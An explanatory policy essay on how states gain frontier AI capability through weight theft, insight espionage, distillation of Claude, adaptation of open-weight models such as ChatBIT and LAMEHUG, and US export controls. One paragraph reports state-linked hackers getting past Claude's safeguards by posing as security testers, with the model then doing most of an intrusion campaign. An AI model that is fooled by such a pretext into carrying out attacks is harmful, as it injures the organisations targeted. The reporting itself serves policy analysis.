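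Theft can also be expensive, depending on the target. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A level 4 operation costs at most $10 million, far less than training either model, but a level 5 operation could cost five times as much as training Gemini Ultra. These budgets are upper limits, and RAND notes that states reuse their tools, so an additional operation may cost them far less. Still, the most capable states can mount only a few top-priority operations, and using one on an AI company leaves fewer for other targets.

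The risk of getting caught is a weaker deterrent than it might seem. RAND found that most sophisticated intruders go undiscovered for years, and its national security interviewees said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. But a state that wants to hide a theft must be careful about how it uses the stolen model, whereas it can openly share a downloaded open-weight model with its universities, contractors and army units.

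Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing models might give an attacker "years of advantage". If so, preventing theft matters a great deal, and the poor security that Zuckerberg described is a reason to improve security. Publishing a model makes guarding it pointless, because anyone can download it.

Poor security also undermines the contrast between states and lone actors, because it exposes a model to individuals as well as states. The level 3 attackers in RAND's table include a single disgruntled employee, and a thief can post the weights online for everyone else. RAND noted that one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

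### Stealing the ideas instead

A state with its own AI industry may have more use for a rival's methods than for its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the 2024 study to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. They drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack, six of them new.

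Weights sit in a few large files, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some insights are short enough to pass on in a casual chat. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal things by accident, and they rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs. Fully protecting insights against leading states would restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does.

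The two kinds of theft help different states. Stolen weights give a state a working model at once. A stolen insight can improve every model the state trains afterwards, but only if it has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. China could use such insights directly, while a government without an AI industry would probably have to sell them or pass them on. Espionage therefore gives China a partial substitute for open weights, and keeping weights closed does little to stop it. Publishing weights may give away more insights, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model.

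### How secure are the laboratories now?

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older assessment, put most laboratories at security level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5, the top level, could take five years of research and heavy investment. Outsiders can't easily check how much has changed. In 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of the requirements for level 5 data centres, which suggests that the industry was still working out what that level requires.

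The known incidents mostly concern information other than weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its systems' design. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

In one of two more cases that came to light in October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden microphone would be better suited to collecting plans and insights than to copying terabytes of data.

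In the other case, described in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. Getting into a company's business software is very different from stealing a model, and the outcome is consistent with Anthropic guarding its weights more closely than its office systems. But in 2024 RAND ranked attackers partly by how many skilled people they had. If AI agents can do some of those people's work, smaller states and private groups may be able to attempt attacks that used to need a large team.

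None of these cases shows that a state has stolen a leading closed model, but such operations rarely become public, so a theft could have happened without being disclosed.

### Distilling a closed model

Distillation is the route with the most public evidence. The attacker sends a closed model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without accessing the closed model's weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies forbid competitors to distill their models without permission.

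In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

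The numbers had grown by June, when Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives higher figures from a September report by Anthropic. The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

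| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure in EconoTimes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
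| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The US government also made this accusation. In April a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which CyberScoop quotes as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. At the end of the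 month OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position but has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

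It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained, because the number of exchanges measures their effort and not how much their models improved. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax evidently thought the outputs were worth having. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress. This suggests that distillation saves time but that a rich Chinese company can do without it, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese AI as a whole depends on copying.

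Distillation therefore gives China a real alternative to American open weights. It offers much less to states without AI companies of their own, because they would still need a model to train and the chips to train it on. Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Closed developers can also limit distillation. In October Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Developers of open-weight models have no such defence, since anyone who downloads the weights can generate as many training examples as their computers allow.

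Several of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish the weights of models they train. Any ability they have taken from a closed American model can then reach governments that could not have trained such a model or distilled one themselves.

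## What do states gain from weights they can simply download?

### The time a state can save

A state that downloads a model avoids the computing needed to train it. Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because its developer published the figures. It was among the strongest models in the world when Meta released it in July 2024, ranking second of the 67 that the research group Epoch AI tracked at that time. Meta reports that the training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which were then the industry's standard. Dividing that figure by the number of chips a country has gives the time it would need to repeat the run:

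| H100 chips available | Time to repeat the training run |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13 days |
| 16,000 | 80 days |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

The middle row is close to what happened, since Meta used up to 16,000 chips, according to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the bottom row, a government that started in July 2024 with 1,000 chips would finish in early 2028, but by mid-2026 the model had already fallen to 169th of the 248 on Epoch AI's list. Such a government would not attempt the run, so the download gives it a model it would not otherwise have.

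A state that downloads weights avoids the work of training them, much of which chip-hours don't measure. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that published figures for training often cover only the final run. They add that experienced engineers are very scarce and that Llama 3 needed more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of carefully prepared text. Meta also counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the 405B model, more than half of them caused by faulty chips or their memory.

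A state that downloads the weights still has to pay to run the model. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Meta as saying it compressed the 405B version to fit on a single server. Almost any government can afford one server, but an intelligence service with thousands of analysts would need many.

The saving also shrinks as training methods improve. Five months after Llama 3.1, DeepSeek released a model that its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found stronger than any other open model. The report puts the final training run at 2.79 million chip-hours, about one eleventh of Meta's figure. A state with 1,000 chips could complete that run in under four months, but this assumes it has engineers as good as DeepSeek's, and very few states do.

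Middle-ranking states, which could adapt a model but not train a leading one, probably save the most. A country with 100,000 chips saves only a couple of weeks of computing and some engineering effort. A country with almost no chips or engineers can run a downloaded model but will struggle to adapt it.

Adapting downloaded weights can take far less computing than training a new model, according to figures that Lu and colleagues collected. Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project used about 76,000 chip-hours to adapt a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to South-East Asian languages. Switzerland used about 6 million to train Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch. On 1,000 chips, that would be three days for Singapore and eight months for Switzerland. Training from scratch did give Switzerland some advantages, including control over the training data. Neither country worries Washington,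 but Iran or Russia could save computing in the same way.

### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

The best-known case of a military adapting an American open-weight model is ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot for intelligence work. In November 2024, Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang revealed in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that its developers included researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The developers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. Reuters called the base model Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, which is when the original Llama was released.

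Fine-tuning can require very few resources. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how Chinese military researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust about 26 million values, while LoRA with a rank of 8 would adjust 2 × 8 × 5,120, or about 82,000, which is 0.3% as many.

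The developers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot derived from Llama, on two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. These results are weak evidence of military value. BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, so a high score does not mean an officer could rely on the answer. The figure of "90% of GPT-4" that appears in accounts of ChatBIT is a claim about Vicuna.

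The PLA researchers could use a small dataset because Meta had already done the expensive work of training the model from scratch. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that their 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, but that compares fine-tuning with training from scratch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to fine-tune Llama models to reason.

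Nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Its developers only described plans to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. Cheung found similar research elsewhere in China's defence industry. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming strategies in simulated air combat and reported scores 25% to 31% higher. Cheung concludes that such work is improving China's defences. A handful of papers and simulations is too little evidence for that, though it does show that PLA researchers found American weights worth using.

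Meta said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Its licence prohibited military use, but Meta could do little to enforce this once the weights were public. Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Until then, the ban had probably constrained the US military more than the PLA, because the US military had reason to respect the licence.

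William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how closely its best scientists worked with American ones. A 2023 CSET study found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general-purpose AI. This supports the view that China has alternatives to American weights, although the figure covers research, not military use. Strong Chinese models are now available, so a PLA laboratory starting a similar project would have little reason to choose Llama.

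### State-linked hackers

The evidence of real operations is firmer in hacking. In July 2025 Ukraine's government cyber-response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The malware sent the model written instructions and got back commands for collecting information from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Russia has no leading model of its own, so this is a state using another country's weights. But the commands were simple enough for APT28 to write itself, and the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the hackers did not get the privacy of running a downloaded copy.

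Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. They got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers could have used a Chinese open-weight model but chose an American closed one, presumably because it was better at the job. Anthropic noticed and banned their accounts.

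### Did Western releases speed up Chinese developers?

A state may also gain indirectly if foreign releases help its companies build better models. Chinese developers' technical reports describe several kinds of borrowing, only some of which depended on published weights.

The sources document relatively little direct reuse of Western weights. Alongside its reasoning model, R1, DeepSeek released six small models, which it made by fine-tuning two of Meta's Llama models and four of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. The two Llama-based models therefore got their new ability from DeepSeek and only their base from Meta. R1 itself was built on DeepSeek's own V3.

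Borrowed designs mattered more, at least early on. Alibaba adopted Llama's approach, with changes, for the first Qwen models (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). It then trained its own weights on up to 3 trillion tokens. Copying a proven design probably saved Alibaba some failed experiments, but a detailed paper without the weights might have saved nearly as many. Llama had itself borrowed its method of encoding word order from a Chinese team.

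DeepSeek relied less on Llama. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview translated by MR Online that Llama's structure was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted to launch a product quickly. DeepSeek had more ambitious goals and designed its own structure. Liang thought Llama was about two generations behind the best models in efficiency. The V3 report credits Western researchers with some ideas, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, but two of V3's main components came from DeepSeek's earlier work.

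Chinese developers also use Western software. Alibaba based Qwen's vocabulary on one OpenAI had published and sped up training with Flash Attention, a program from American academics. DeepSeek wrote its own training software, though it ran on Nvidia chips. OpenAI shared its vocabulary while keeping GPT-4's weights private, so a ban on publishing weights would not have stopped this kind of sharing.

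Western openness as a whole very likely helped Chinese developers in 2023. The weights alone seem to have helped less, and none of these reports measures how many months of development they saved. Companies also have reasons to play down how much they relied on competitors' work, and their reports would probably not mention unauthorised distillation.

By 2026 Chinese developers, rather than American ones, supplied most of the popular open-weight models, and foreign governments were building on them. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which had used Llama and Google's Gemma, released a version based on Qwen in November 2025. Just Security argues that most governments will never be able to build frontier models and will adapt open ones, so ending American releases would push them towards Chinese models. If so, American restrictions now do little to limit what a third country can download. They would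 matter again if an American developer were about to publish a model much better than the Chinese ones.

### The AI Diffusion rule

NTIA warned in 2024 that open weights could undermine US controls on chip exports. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended those controls to model weights for the first time. Its AI Diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule exempted any model whose weights were public.

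The Commerce Department gave two main reasons for the exemption. It judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it noted that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. The threshold bears this out. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives

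6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or a little over a third of the limit. The rule would not have covered Llama even if Meta had kept it closed.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open development outside the controls and so undermined their purpose. The rule made this worse by also exempting closed models that used less compute than the strongest open one, so a developer could have loosened the controls on its competitors by publishing a large enough model. A limit based on compute also misses models that are trained efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the same formula puts it at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one thirtieth of the limit, yet DeepSeek rated it comparable to leading closed models of the time.

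According to Just Security, controlling open weights would have required developers to check who their users were, which would have ended open access and held back American innovation without doing much about foreign risks.

The rule did not last long enough to test either argument. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Their objections were mostly about chips rather than weights.

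### Export measures in 2026

A year later the same administration used export controls against a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* traces the order to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on hacking tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (CNA 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump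 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order worked at once because Anthropic ran the models itself. But it gave foreign governments a reason to prefer open models. Lu and colleagues had warned in February that when a government buys access to a model, the vendor may suspend the service without notice. Any ministry that depended on Claude saw that risk in June, when a downloaded model would have kept working.

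In the summer, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the technology industry campaigned against the idea, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington was almost certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to them. Listing them might slow their next models, but it would not remove the weights they had already published. Beijing was apparently considering export limits of its own, including on open-weight models. If it went ahead, states that rely on Chinese releases could lose access to future ones.

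The two sides also disagreed about how open models affect the market, though neither said much about foreign armies. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. It calls on the government to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks before release.

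In November the United States returned to chip controls. A rule that took effect on the 19th requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

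The rule could therefore slow the supply of new Chinese weights to every country that uses them. It does much less to limit the use of weights that are already public. A state could repeat Singapore's 76,000 chip-hours of adaptation in about 16 days with 200 chips, far fewer than it would need to train a leading model.
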